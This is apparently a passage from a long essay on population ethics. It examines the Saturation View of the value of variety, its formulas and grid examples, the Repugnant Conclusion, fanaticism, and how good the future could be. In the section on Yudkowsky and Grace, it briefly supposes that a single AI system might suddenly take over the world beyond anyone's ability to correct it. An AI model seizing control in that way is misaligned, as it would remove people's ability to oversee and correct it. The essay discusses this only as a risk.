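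Livermore compares the problem to the levelling-down objection, which critics raise against the view that equality is good in itself. If one person is at 10 and another is at 2, we could make them equal by lowering the first to 2. An egalitarian has to say this would be better in one respect, even though it harms one person and helps no one. Many philosophers remain egalitarians despite this objection, so a similar objection to variety need not be decisive.

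The comparison isn't exact, however, because achieving equality often improves someone's life. Redistribution can also produce equality by moving both people to 6, which benefits the person who was at 2 even if the two live in sealed rooms and never learn of each other. In the same rooms, replacing a meal with an equally good massage adds variety but benefits nobody.

Chappell questions the objection's premise that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. Total utilitarians think it can be wrong not to create a large, happy population. But if we don't create those people, our choice is worse for nobody, because they never exist. So total utilitarians must accept that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone, and Chappell thinks this leaves room for holism.

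This helps when the two worlds would contain different people, but less when the same people would exist in both, because the painter at 98 can then complain that she could have been at 100. MacAskill compares her to a moment in a varied life that could have been the best possible moment but wasn't. We don't object to such a moment, because the life as a whole is richer. But the person who has the lesser moment also benefits from the richer life, whereas the painter doesn't benefit from the mathematician's life.

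### Who gets the medicine?

Livermore's Lifesaving Medicine case shows more clearly how valuing diversity can disadvantage particular people. We can save either the members of a small group with a rare culture or an equal number of people from a large, homogeneous one. Since the members of the small group have experiences that few others share, diversity gives us a reason to save them rather than the others.

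Livermore accepts that this may conflict with treating people with equal respect. He asks whether people would agree to the rule before knowing which group they would belong to. They might want insurance against being poor or sick, but it's unclear why they would want it against being unusual, since unusual people can be rich and powerful. He suggests that equal respect may matter enough here to ignore diversity altogether.

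He thinks diversity is more likely to prevail in a second case, where we must decide who gets a scarce fertility treatment. That choice mainly affects who will come into existence, and no future child can complain that we passed them over. But the would-be parents already exist, and a couple from the larger group could reasonably ask why their infertility should matter less because their culture is common.

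Forethought acknowledges a similar problem with treating whole lives as the things that saturate. The theory could then favor helping someone with a very unusual life over helping someone worse off with an ordinary one, even if the person with the unusual life would benefit less. This is a major reason MacAskill prefers to apply the theory to experiences. Two people with very different lives may both enjoy food, music and the company of friends, so there is less reason to favor one of them. The problem remains when only a few people can have a certain kind of experience, as may be true in the small group.

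How often variety overrides other values depends on how much weight variety has. Baum and Owe imagine a genie that can rearrange the whole universe in whatever way is morally best. To produce as much welfare as possible, it might have to repeat one pattern everywhere. One of them would accept this and use diversity only to break ties, while the other would give up a little welfare for diversity. If diversity only breaks ties, a million copies of one life with a welfare of 100 are better than a million varied lives at 99. If diversity has a small weight of its own, the varied lives might be better, because they give up only 1% of the total welfare. They would probably not be better if each were at 50.

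## How can the value of variety be written as a formula?

To decide whether a million varied lives at 99 are better than a million copies at 100, we need a rule that assigns a number to a whole population. Giving diversity "a small weight" isn't enough, because the rule also has to specify which lives or experiences are alike and how much a near copy adds. Ecologists and economists have several measures of variety, but didn't design them to rank futures, and the obvious ways of adapting them go wrong.

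### Kinds and distances

The science policy researcher Andy Stirling divides diversity into three parts. He uses "variety" to mean the number of kinds, "balance" to mean how evenly the members are spread across those kinds, and "disparity" to mean how much the kinds differ. A town with 99 bakers and one sailor has as many kinds as a town with 50 of each, but less balance. A town of bakers and pastry cooks has less disparity than a town of bakers and sailors.

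Livermore objects to measures that use only the number of kinds and their balance, because they treat two species of ant as no more alike than an ant and a primate. He prefers to use the distances between members, as Weitzman did in *On Diversity* (1992). In Livermore's version, we start with any member of the set and repeatedly add the remaining member closest to one already included, noting the distance each time. The set's diversity is the sum of these distances. If two species of ant are 1 apart and each is 10 from a primate, the two ants score 1, an ant and the primate score 10, and all three score 11. An exact copy adds nothing, because its distance from the original is zero.

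The score also depends on whether we compare experiences or lives. Livermore imagines two worlds in which three people each have three experiences. In one, everyone has X, then Y, then Z. In the other, Abe has X, Y and Z, Betty has X, Y and Y, and Caleb has X, Z and Z. Each experience occurs three times in both worlds, so the worlds are equally diverse if we compare experiences. If we compare lives, the first world scores zero, because it contains three copies of one life, and the second scores higher. Livermore thinks lives are the more natural unit, since it is hard to isolate a single experience from the rest of someone's life.

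We still have to combine diversity with welfare. In *What to Preserve*, Weitzman notes that nothing prevents us from adding other benefits to the diversity score. Suppose there are ten kinds of life, and having all ten earns a bonus worth 5,000 units of welfare. A thousand people spread over the ten kinds, each with a welfare of 99, are then better than a thousand copies with a welfare of 100, which gain 1,000 in welfare but lose the bonus. With 10,000 people, the copies gain 10,000 and are better. But because this measure ignores balance, the best plan in both cases is to make nearly everyone a copy and keep one person of each other kind, which earns the whole bonus and loses almost no welfare.

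### Does an exact copy add anything?

Another approach is to give copies no value. One possible reason is that a copy of an experience might not be an additional experience. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification.

Bostrom defends Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would create no further pain, so a hedonist would have no moral reason to avoid it. The problem is worse if the universe is infinite, as he thinks quite likely. Random processes would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, so under Unification nothing we did could add pain or pleasure to the world. Unification would also mean that your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state that existed nowhere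 else, and stop at 10:34.

He also argues that Unification would undermine evidence. Suppose the cosmic background radiation has a temperature of 2.7 K. In an infinite universe, some observers will mistakenly measure 3.1 K, but far more will measure 2.7 K, so our own measurement is evidence of the true temperature. If identical experiences counted as one, each possible experience of either measurement would occur exactly once, and correct readings would no longer be more common than mistaken ones.

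These arguments show that copies are real experiences, but they don't show how much value each copy adds. Someone could accept Duplication and still think that the millionth copy adds less value than the first.

MacAskill points out in his replies to critics that a rule that counted only distinct experiences would also reward trivial differences. Suppose the best possible experience is worth 100. A thousand exact copies would together be worth 100, but a thousand versions that differed only slightly in the shade of some background object would be worth 100,000. The best future would then consist of almost identical experiences, which is not what defenders of variety had in mind. MacAskill tried to base his own theory on Unification, but this implication didn't fit the intuition he started from. To avoid it, a formula has to value an exact copy and an almost exact copy almost equally.

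### The Saturation View

The Saturation View uses a map to write the value of variety as a formula. Forethought published a first draft in April 2026, and MacAskill and Tarsney plan to develop it into a joint paper.

Each point on the map is a type, meaning a qualitative kind of life or experience. The type of an experience might include whether it is visual or auditory, how complex it is, what it is about, and whether it feels like awe or contentment. The type doesn't include how good the experience is, so two experiences of the same type can differ in welfare. The distance between two types represents how similar they are, and a measure, written μ, gives the size of each region of the map.

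MacAskill compares the map to a dark colour wheel with a small light above each point. A new experience sends current to the light at its own point and, more weakly, to lights nearby. More current makes a region brighter, but by less and less, and its brightness approaches a maximum without ever reaching it. A world is better the more of the wheel it lights up.

The calculation has three steps. First, we find the positive intensity at each point s by adding up what every good experience contributes there:

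I⁺(s) = f(w₁)σ(t₁, s) + f(w₂)σ(t₂, s) + …

Here wᵢ is the welfare of an experience and tᵢ is its type. The function f can leave welfare as it is, or flatten out as welfare rises, which favors the worse off, as in prioritarianism. The weight σ is 1 at the experience's own type, falls with distance from that type, and is 0 beyond a certain distance.

Next, a saturation function φ turns intensity into brightness. It starts at 0, rises ever more slowly and approaches 1. We then do the same for bad experiences, using the size of their negative welfare to get a separate negative intensity I⁻(s). Finally, we add up the brightness over the whole map:

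V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s).

The cap C(s) is the value that point s contributes when it is fully lit. The caps must add up to a finite total, so a world's value can't exceed that total however many beings it contains.

The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* argues that nobody could map and score experience in this way, because people discover what is worth caring about by living their own lives, and no planner could collect that knowledge and compute with it. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could use the formula as a plan, but a weaker reason to doubt it as an account of which worlds are better, since total utilitarianism also adds up quantities that nobody can measure precisely.

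### A map with nine cells

Forethought illustrates the view with a three-by-three grid in which each cell represents one type and has a cap of 1. The saturation function is φ(x) = x/(x + 1). The eight outer cells are for beings whose welfare is at least 0.01 above or below zero. Each of these beings divides its welfare equally among its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally. The centre cell is for beings with welfare closer to zero, and their welfare goes only to that cell.

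Suppose red is the top left corner and purple is the next cell along, in the middle of the top row. Two red beings have welfare 3 and 5, and a purple being has welfare 6. A corner type lights four cells, so the red beings send 8/4 = 2 to each. An edge type lights six cells, so the purple being sends 6/6 = 1 to each. The positive intensities are:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 |
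| Middle | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four cells with intensity 3 each have a brightness of 3/4, and the two with intensity 1 each have a brightness of 1/2, so the positive total is 3 + 1 = 4. A turquoise being in another corner, with welfare −4, sends a negative intensity of 1 to each of four cells, for a negative total of 4 × 1/2 = 2. The world's value is 4 − 2 = 2.

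Copies of one type can never light more than six cells, and no cell's brightness reaches 1, so a monoculture always scores less than 6. A world with all the outer types lights all nine cells and can approach 9. The gap depends on how much welfare there is:

| Total welfare | All of one edge type | Divided equally among the eight outer types |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.49 |
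| 60 | 5.45 | 7.71 |
| 6,000 | 5.99 | 8.98 |

Variety hardly matters in the first row, because no cell has enough welfare for diminishing returns to have much effect. With 6,000 units, variety increases the value by about half.

Forethought intends the full view to saturate far more slowly than this. One option is to use φ(x) = x/(1 + xᵏ)^(1/k), where a larger k keeps the function close to a straight line for longer. If k is 10, it is still within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line when the region is half as bright as it can get. Another option is to set the scale so that it takes trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to reach halfway. A reader of Forethought's newsletter who has an identical twin asked whether he now has less moral worth than other people. Under either option, his life would add almost exactly as much value as if he had no twin.

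Vitalik, another critic, worries that the view favors inequality. If a billion people live similar, moderately good lives, it might imply that any extra resources should go to a few people who would become tycoons, because no tycoons exist yet. MacAskill accepts that this can happen. But welfare isn't part of a type, so the tycoons would have to live in a meaningfully different way, not just be better off. He adds that inequality is never an improvement when variety stays the same. If f leaves welfare unchanged, two beings of one type produce the same intensity whether their welfare levels are 5 and 5 or 9 and 1. If f is the square root, the equal pair produces more, about 4.5 compared with 4.

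This last reply assumes that a being's reach doesn't depend on its welfare, but the general theory allows reach to grow with welfare. Suppose a being at 9 also contributes half its intensity to each of two neighbouring cells, while beings at 5 or below contribute only to their own. The pair at 5 and 5 scores 10/11, or about 0.9. The pair at 9 and 1 scores the same in its own cell and about 0.8 in each neighbouring cell, for a total of about 2.5. So on some versions of the view, inequality can be better even among beings of the same type.

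### The Mere Addition Paradox

Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox leads to the Repugnant Conclusion in two steps that look harmless. Suppose 100 people each have welfare 100. We raise them to 101 and add 99,900 people at welfare 1. This doesn't seem worse, because everyone who already existed gains and the new lives are worth living. Next, we move all 100,000 people to 1.5. Total welfare rises from 110,000 to 150,000 and everyone is now equal, so this looks like an improvement. It follows that 100,000 people at 1.5 are better than 100 people at 100, and with larger numbers we can bring the final level as close to zero as we like.

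The Saturation View accepts the first step as long as the original people keep their types, but it can reject the second. If the original people had moments of creative insight and nobody at welfare level 1.5 does, those types disappear, and this loss can outweigh the gain in welfare and equality. Forethought keeps a restricted version of the principle behind the second step: if two worlds contain the same beings with the same types, the one with higher average welfare and a more equal distribution is better. This version doesn't lead to the Repugnant Conclusion if some types never occur at very low welfare, because lowering everyone to that level would eliminate those types.

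In the nine-cell grid, beings barely above zero light only the centre, so together they score less than 1, however many there are. A single being at 1.2 in an edge cell scores 6 × 0.2/1.2 = 1, which is better than any number of them. This result is implausibly strong because the grid saturates so quickly. In the full view, only an enormous excellent population would be better than every population of barely good lives.

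### How much rests on low-welfare confinement?

Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion here depends on an assumption that Forethought calls low-welfare confinement, which is that the best possible world of barely good lives or experiences is worse than the best possible world of better ones. If barely good beings could occupy all nine cells and light their neighbours too, enough of them would bring the score close to 9, and the Repugnant Conclusion would follow.

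One defence is that the map is only a way of organising our judgements about value. A future that contains nothing wonderful seems to be missing a great deal, so we should draw the map to reflect this. Paolo Lammens, commenting on Forethought's post, calls the assumption an ad hoc patch and thinks barely good lives might well come in more varieties than excellent ones. Chappell anticipates a similar complaint about holism in general, that once we stop adding up lives, we have so many options that choosing among them can look like fitting a curve to our intuitions. He replies that it is normal in ethics to adjust principles and judgements until they fit together, though he grants that atomism is simpler. His reply is fair, but if we draw the map to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, the fact that the view avoids that conclusion is no further evidence for it.

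Forethought's other defence doesn't depend on the conclusion we want. A bicycle ride can be barely pleasant, but it is hard to imagine a barely positive experience of the sublime. If many types of experience exist only at high welfare and few exist only at low welfare, barely good experiences will include fewer types. Forethought also argues that the range of barely positive welfare is tiny compared with the range above it. That argument is weaker, because welfare isn't part of a type, and a narrow range of welfare could still contain many types.

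In Livermore's Small World, 100,000 people have extremely fulfilling and varied lives. His Big World has a larger population whose lives are just as varied but barely worth living. Livermore doubts that preferring Big World would be truly repugnant. A defender of the Saturation View has to reply either that barely good lives couldn't be that varied, or that much of their variety isn't worth having.

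The defence based on experiences also fails for what Parfit called rollercoaster lives, in which great joys and great suffering almost cancel out. Such lives can contain every type of joy and still be barely worth living. If the view applies to whole lives, we would have to deny that these lives are diverse in the sense that matters, and if it applies to experiences, their joys count in full. In the nine-cell grid, suppose each life combines joys of all eight outer types with a huge number of mild discomforts that belong in the centre. As the number of lives grows, the value of the joys approaches 9 and the disvalue of the discomforts approaches 1. Subtracting one from the other gives a total that approaches 8, so with enough of these lives the world is better than any population of excellent lives that scores less than 8. Forethought accepts a rollercoaster version of the Repugnant Conclusion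 and doesn't find it repugnant, but it is commissioning research on whether most people agree.

MacAskill leans towards experiences anyway, mainly to avoid giving priority to people with unusual lives.

Another way out of the paradox is to reject its first step, as Chappell does. He argues that adding something good can make a whole worse, as laughter does at a funeral. The 99,900 people at welfare 1 have lives worth living, but adding them turns a flourishing world into a mostly mediocre one. This doesn't commit him to average utilitarianism, because he thinks more good lives would probably improve a world of only a hundred people, even if the new lives were slightly less good than the existing ones.

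This route needs no assumption about which types exist at low welfare. But Chappell must accept that adding many mediocre lives can be worse than adding one slightly bad life, which is a form of the Sadistic Conclusion. He thinks this is less surprising than it sounds, since a life just above zero and a life just below it are almost equally good. On the Saturation View, adding good experiences to a finite world never makes it worse, because φ always rises.

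### A ceiling on value

Total utilitarianism has trouble with small probabilities as well as large populations. If we rank gambles by expected value, total utilitarianism implies what philosophers call fanaticism, the view that for any guaranteed outcome, however good, and any chance, however small, some prize is large enough that we should give up the guarantee for that chance of winning it.

The Saturation View avoids this because no outcome can be worth more than the cap. If a guaranteed outcome B has value V(B) and the highest possible value is V(max), then B is better than any gamble that succeeds with a probability below V(B)/V(max) and otherwise gives nothing. In the nine-cell grid, a guaranteed value of 4.5 is better than a 49% chance of even the highest possible value.

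A well-known argument for fanaticism uses a series of small steps. It seems worth giving up a certain outcome for a 99.9% chance of ten times as much welfare. But if we accept 50,000 such trades in a row, we end up with about one chance in 5 billion trillion of an unimaginably large amount of welfare. On the Saturation View, we can say where to stop. Suppose all nine cells start with intensity 1. The first three trades raise it to 10, 100 and 1,000. The fourth would raise each cell's brightness only from about 0.999 to 0.9999, which isn't worth another 0.1% risk of losing everything.

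A newsletter reader asked why there should be a ceiling, since a logarithm also gives diminishing returns but has no upper limit. With a logarithm, a large enough number of barely good lives could match any excellent population, and a large enough prize could justify any gamble. MacAskill answers that there is only so much of the map to light. This makes sense if the map is finite. If it is infinite, total value has a limit only if the caps shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. A preference for variety explains why copies should add less, but it gives us no reason to expect the caps to shrink that fast.

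A ceiling also causes problems. Another reader of the newsletter objected that if enough people had already lived blissful lives of some kind, giving one person the first M&M could be better than giving the same kind of bliss to infinitely many others. The same thing happens in the grid. Suppose one edge type already has 6 million units of welfare, so each of its six cells has an intensity of 1 million. Adding unlimited further welfare of that type would raise the score by less than 0.000006. A new pleasure worth only 0.01, in a far corner that still has two dark cells, would raise it by about 0.005, over 800 times as much. If the cells saturated more slowly, this would happen only with far larger populations, but no choice of scale rules it out.

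### Infinite worlds

If the universe contains infinitely many happy beings, total welfare is infinite and nothing we do can increase it. A world with infinitely many beings at welfare level 2 has the same total as one with infinitely many at level 1. If there is also infinite suffering, the total is undefined. Some theories deal with this by adding up welfare within ever larger regions of space, but then moving identical happy planets closer together can improve a world, even though the distance between them seems irrelevant to how good it is.

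On the Saturation View, infinite intensity gives full brightness, so every world has a finite value. In the nine-cell grid, infinitely many beings of one edge type score exactly 6. Adding a single being at welfare 4 in a far corner gives two dark cells an intensity of 1 and raises the score to 7. The draft's formal definition covers only worlds with finitely many beings, so the infinite case still needs a precise statement.

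But an infinite universe might already contain infinitely many examples of every type. Nothing we did would then make the world better or worse. Several readers raised this objection, which resembles Bostrom's argument against Unification. If it is absurd that our actions can't add any pain because every possible pain already exists, it seems equally absurd that they can add pain but can't make the world worse.

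Forethought considers accepting this, but leans towards measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. If a region has infinite intensity N, its brightness is N/(N + 1), which is infinitesimally less than 1. Another being with welfare w then adds about w/N². This infinitesimal amount is proportional to w, so we can still compare ways of helping beings of the same type. Comparisons between different types are harder, because they depend on which type's infinity is larger. The usual way of constructing hyperreal numbers also involves an arbitrary choice that can affect comparisons. Forethought argues that this choice would matter only for ties between worlds whose ordinary values are equal, but in a fully saturated universe every choice we face would be such a tie.

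### Populations that do not overlap

The Saturation View isn't separable, but one population affects the value of another only if they light some of the same region. Otherwise, their combined value is the sum of their separate values. The nine-cell grid is too small to show this, because every type lights the centre. In a much larger grid, a being at welfare 9 and away from the edges sends 1 to each of nine cells and scores 4.5. Two such beings whose types are far apart on the grid score 9 together, while two of the same type score 9 × 2/3 = 6.

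Forethought proposes that each being should cover only a tiny part of the map of possible experiences. Distant aliens and ancient Egyptians would then matter to our choices only if we were considering creating experiences like theirs. Even then, saturation would make a noticeable difference only if there were enormous numbers of them. By contrast, on Ng's variable-value view, almost any existing population changes how much value a new one adds.

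Another commenter on the post, Tobias Häberli, doesn't think this helps as much as it seems to. If enough similar lives exist elsewhere, one more deeply happy life adds almost nothing, and we may never be able to find out whether those lives exist. Forethought treats these cases as too unusual to worry about much. Häberli replies that the Repugnant Conclusion also depends on enormous populations, so anyone who proposes a theory to avoid it can't dismiss other objections just because they involve large numbers.

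### Suffering that costs almost nothing

Forethought regards the Saturation View's treatment of suffering as the strongest objection to it. If suffering saturates in the same way as happiness, once there is enough of one kind, more of it makes the world hardly any worse. Suppose each of the four cells that a corner type lights already has a negative intensity of 1 million. Any amount of further suffering of that type lowers the score by less than 0.000004. A faint pleasure worth 0.001 raises the score by about 0.001 if the centre has no positive intensity yet. On this view, it would therefore be better to add that one pleasure along with a trillion more beings tortured in that way than to do nothing. Häberli says that, for the victim, torture is no less bad because others have already suffered it.

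The same version of the view implies that varied suffering is worse than uniform suffering. In the grid, a hell with every type of torture can approach −9, while a hell with only one type stays above −6. To avoid this, MacAskill suggests we could treat all bad experiences as a single type. The variety of tortures would then make no difference, but additional suffering would still count for less and less as the total grew.

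*The Reified Referent*, a later critique, raises the concern that valuing variety could favor lives that swing between extremes of joy and suffering over calmer ones with the same total welfare. Since welfare isn't part of a type, wider swings alone don't add variety. But if the most intense joys and pains belong to types that calmer lives lack, and pains of those types are already common, valuing variety could favor the lives with wider swings.

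We could instead add up suffering without limit, as Livermore's view implies. Every victim would then count in full, but the formula would again be fanatical. Because happiness would still have a ceiling, the certainty of a billion galaxies of suffering would be better than an almost certain utopia that carried a minuscule chance of some much larger number of barely bad lives. We could avoid this by setting a floor for suffering that is further from zero than the ceiling for happiness, but some amounts of suffering would then be too bad for any amount of happiness to outweigh.

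MacAskill argues that any theory with a lower limit on value has a problem of this kind if we rank gambles by expected value. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the universe is otherwise empty and a 50% chance that it already contains enormous suffering. We can do nothing, or we can choose an option that adds one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. If the existing suffering is close enough to the limit, the trillion lives make almost no difference to the total value, so the theory implies that we should choose that option. He concludes that we have to accept fanaticism, accept that adding vast suffering can count for almost nothing, or evaluate gambles differently.

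With slower saturation and a very distant floor, additional suffering would count for little only in worlds with astronomical numbers of near copies. MacAskill thinks our intuitions about such worlds may be unreliable, but he designed the theory for them. A civilisation that can run endless copies of its happiest mind can also run endless copies of a mind in agony, and under the theory it would have less and less reason to stop as the copies accumulated.

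## How much would holism change what counts as a very good future?

Suppose a hundred billion people are alive at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They choose among many cultures, war has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill call this common-sense utopia and ask how close it comes to the best future humanity could achieve. On the Saturation View, which values variety, it could still fall far short, even though it contains many ways of life.

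### Easygoing and fussy views

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the value of a future with gambles. Extinction scores 0, and the best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, scores 1. A future scores 0.4 if getting it for certain is as good as a 40% chance of the best feasible future and a 60% chance of extinction. They call a future that scores above 0.5 "mostly great" and one above 0.9 a "eutopia".

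On an easygoing view, many likely futures are mostly great, while on a fussy view few are. To tell them apart, we suppose that humanity survives but people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. The view is fussy if a mostly great future is then very unlikely, say below 1%. Common-sense utopia can still be wonderful on a fussy view, because a score of 0.01 means only that something else would be a hundred times better.

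Total utilitarianism is fussy because it puts no limit on value. About 20 billion galaxies are within our reach, so an ideal civilisation that never left the Milky Way would score one 20-billionth. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best experiences are probably far better per unit of resources than almost all others. A civilisation that settled every galaxy would therefore still score only 0.1 if its lives produced a tenth as much welfare per unit of resources as the best ones.

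Whether a ceiling on value makes a good score easier to reach depends on what the ceiling covers. If it applies to the whole universe, and the universe is vast, humanity can change the total only slightly. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough change, so value again grows almost in proportion to our resources, and the view is fussy for the same reasons as before.

The ceiling could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. Suppose x common-sense utopias are worth x/(x + 1), so one is worth 1/2, and a civilisation fills 10²² stars with good things, except for one star's worth of equally bad ones. If we score the good and the bad separately, the good is worth just under 1 and the bad subtracts 1/2, so the civilisation does no better than one common-sense utopia. If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the formula, the result is almost 1.

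Only this last kind of view is easygoing, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible. It implies that if good and bad things filled millions of galaxies and exactly cancelled out, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would raise the score from 0 to 1/2.

### Where holistic views fall

Holism doesn't make a view easygoing. Tarsney and Thomas showed that average and variable-value views behave like critical-level views when the background population is large enough. They are then nearly linear in resources, which makes them fussy. With no background population, a civilisation's size doesn't matter under average utilitarianism, but the standard for its quality is still high. If the best feasible average welfare is 1,000, a civilisation that averages 100 achieves a tenth of the best feasible value, whether it fills one planet or every galaxy.

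The Saturation View fits this scheme less neatly. It puts a ceiling on the value of the whole universe, but distant aliens don't make our contribution nearly linear. They use up value only in the parts of the map that they light, and we could still come close to filling the rest.

By default, the Saturation View also scores good and bad separately, so a little suffering can cancel much of a future's value. Suppose every region of the map has a million times the happiness it needs to reach half its maximum brightness. One millionth as much suffering, spread in the same way, would cancel half the value. If each region had only enough happiness to reach half brightness, the same proportion of suffering would cancel about two millionths of the value. So a tiny proportion of suffering makes a large difference only when happiness is close to saturation.

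### Multiplying instead of averaging

Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that the value of a future might be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A future of happy, free clones could then fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity. If ten factors each score 0.9, their average is 0.9, but their product is only about 0.35. If one of the ten falls to 0.1, the average is still 0.82, but the product drops to about 0.04.

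In their simplest model, each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile also scores about 0.03, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. Fewer than 2% of futures score at least half that.

The assumption that the factors are independent matters a lot. A society wise enough to get freedom right might also get happiness and diversity right. If all five factors always had the same score, about 13% of futures would be at least half as good as the one at the 99.9th percentile. Great futures would still be uncommon, but several times as likely as they would be if the factors were independent.

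Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplying with the example of someone whose life goes well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression. That person's welfare may be closer to that of a typical life than to that of the best lives. This is a good reason to multiply within a life, but it doesn't show that diversity across a population works the same way. Total utilitarianism also multiplies, using the number of people and their average welfare, so what makes the view holistic is including diversity as a factor.

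### One experience for ever

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an extreme example of a missing factor. He imagined a mind with almost every human value except boredom, meaning our desire not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind might find one highly optimised experience and replay it forever. He concluded that losing a single value could leave the future with almost no worth.

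He didn't expect other minds to develop boredom on their own. An efficient agent needs to explore its options for a while, but can then spend most of its time repeating the best one it has found. Humans want a steady supply of novelty because of how we happened to evolve.

The researcher Katja Grace, whose reply Forethought mentions, thinks we could do much better than this without getting human values exactly right. Yudkowsky's examples leave out an entire value, which she compares to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. She expects that a system that learned from examples would make different errors and produce mostly realistic faces. She also doubts that small errors would last, unless one system suddenly took over the world and nobody could correct it. She guesses that we might end up with a wondrous utopia that isn't the best one possible.

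In his 2026 replies to critics, MacAskill argues that if the Saturation View is even roughly right, a very good future is still a very narrow target. A future could contain a wide range of lives, all of them utterly joyful, yet achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if those lives were all human in origin or inspiration. It would leave out the alien and artificial forms that make up most of the possible kinds of life.

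Grace and MacAskill could both be right. Forethought suggests that getting close to the maximum value would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. If the map has a trillion trillion equal regions, one experience repeated forever covers about one of them. A future that covered 1% of the map would be ten billion trillion times better, but would still miss 99% of the value.

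### Testing MacAskill's claim

How much value a human-like future misses depends on how much of the map human-like lives cover. A future limited to those lives can achieve at most 1% of the total value if they account for 1% of the value on the map, but it could be mostly great if they account for 60%. Forethought leaves open whether an independent notion of similarity could determine how much of the map they cover. A commenter on *The Saturation View: some responses* points out that choosing how to combine lives into a total is itself a value judgement, so someone who thinks love and friendship matter more than any alien counterpart could draw a map made up mostly of human-like lives. It would be hard for MacAskill to object, because he uses the same freedom to confine barely good lives to a small region.

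The claim also depends on how much welfare a civilisation can produce. Suppose the map has 100 regions of equal value, human-like lives can light only one of them, and welfare costs the same to produce everywhere. If x units of welfare give a region a brightness of x/(x + 1), we get the following values:

| Units of welfare | Human-like lives only | Spread over all 100 regions | Share achieved by human-like lives |
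|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 | 99% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 51% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 9.1 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 91 | 1% |

Leaving out inhuman lives loses almost none of the value in the first row and nearly all of it in the last. Forethought wants the map to saturate very slowly, so that the view agrees with total utilitarianism in ordinary cases. But the slower it saturates, the more welfare a civilisation must produce before MacAskill's claim becomes true. A civilisation spread over billions of galaxies might produce enough, but one that stayed in our solar system might not. In that case, the main problem with common-sense utopia would be its small size, as it is for total utilitarians.

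Finally, the score compares a future with the best one we could feasibly achieve, so lacking kinds of minds that nobody can create doesn't lower the score. Many kinds of inhuman minds may be impossible to build, or aliens may already have built so many that we could add little by building more. Human-like lives might then be the most valuable thing we could contribute. MacAskill's claim therefore depends on facts about minds and aliens, as well as on a judgement about which kinds of variety matter.

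### Variety as a public good

Even people who value variety might fail to produce it. MacAskill imagines many future beings who each try to make their own lives as good as possible and all settle on the same life, or a few very similar ones. If they value variety, they might all prefer that different groups live very differently. Variety would then be a moral public good, something that many people want for moral reasons but that each has too little reason to provide alone.

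Suppose ten groups can each choose among ten kinds of life. One kind gives its members a welfare of 100, and the other nine give 99. Each group scores a future by its own welfare plus half a point for every kind of life that exists anywhere.

If all the groups choose the best life, each scores the future at 100.5. A group that switched to another life alone would lose a point of welfare and gain half a point for variety, so it would score the future at 100. But if every group chose a different life, nine would score the future at 104 and one at 105. All of them would prefer this to uniformity, but it wouldn't be stable without an agreement, because any of the nine could raise its score to 104.5 by copying the group with the best life.

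This partly answers Thornley's objection that moving from copies to variety makes somebody worse off and nobody better off. Nine groups do have lower welfare, but they accept the loss for the sake of something they value. The answer works only if people care about variety, because otherwise they have no reason to make the agreement. Even then, a uniform world is still a great loss on the Saturation View.

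### Dividing the galaxies

People who disagree about what is valuable can sometimes bargain too. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a case in which most people would be satisfied with common-sense utopia, while a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority could take every other galaxy. Both would get nearly everything they want, because one galaxy is enough for the majority's bounded view and is only a tiny share of the total for the utilitarians to give up.

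Someone who accepts the Saturation View could make a similar bargain with a total utilitarian who wants endless copies of the happiest life. In the map with 100 regions, it takes 900 units of welfare to bring every region to 90% of its maximum brightness. If a civilisation can produce 90,000 units, that uses 1% of its resources, leaving 99% for copies. If it can produce only 1 unit, every region stays dim and the value of variety has hardly begun to level off. Each side would then get about half of what it wants from half of the resources, so neither would gain much by bargaining.

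Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe hybrid goods, which satisfy two views at once. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. Such a compromise is less likely between two groups that each want to fill the universe with a different ideal experience. Similarly, two people who worship different gods may find less room for compromise with each other than either would with an environmentalist.

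Bargaining can also make things worse. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her resources. If we score good and bad separately, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value. Bargaining also requires people with different values to hold some power, and a majority might ban what a minority values most. After weighing these possibilities, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if we survive, at 5–10% of what it could be, up from his earlier estimate of below 1%.

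### Can these comparisons guide action?

Estimates like these strongly affect priorities. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future would be 10% as good as it could be. Guaranteeing survival would then add 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%), while making the future as good as possible if we survive would add 72% (80% × 90%), which is 36 times as much. If the future would instead be 60% as good as it could be, the gains are 12% and 32%, and the ratio falls below 3. Someone could move from one estimate to the other just by changing how they map possible experiences.

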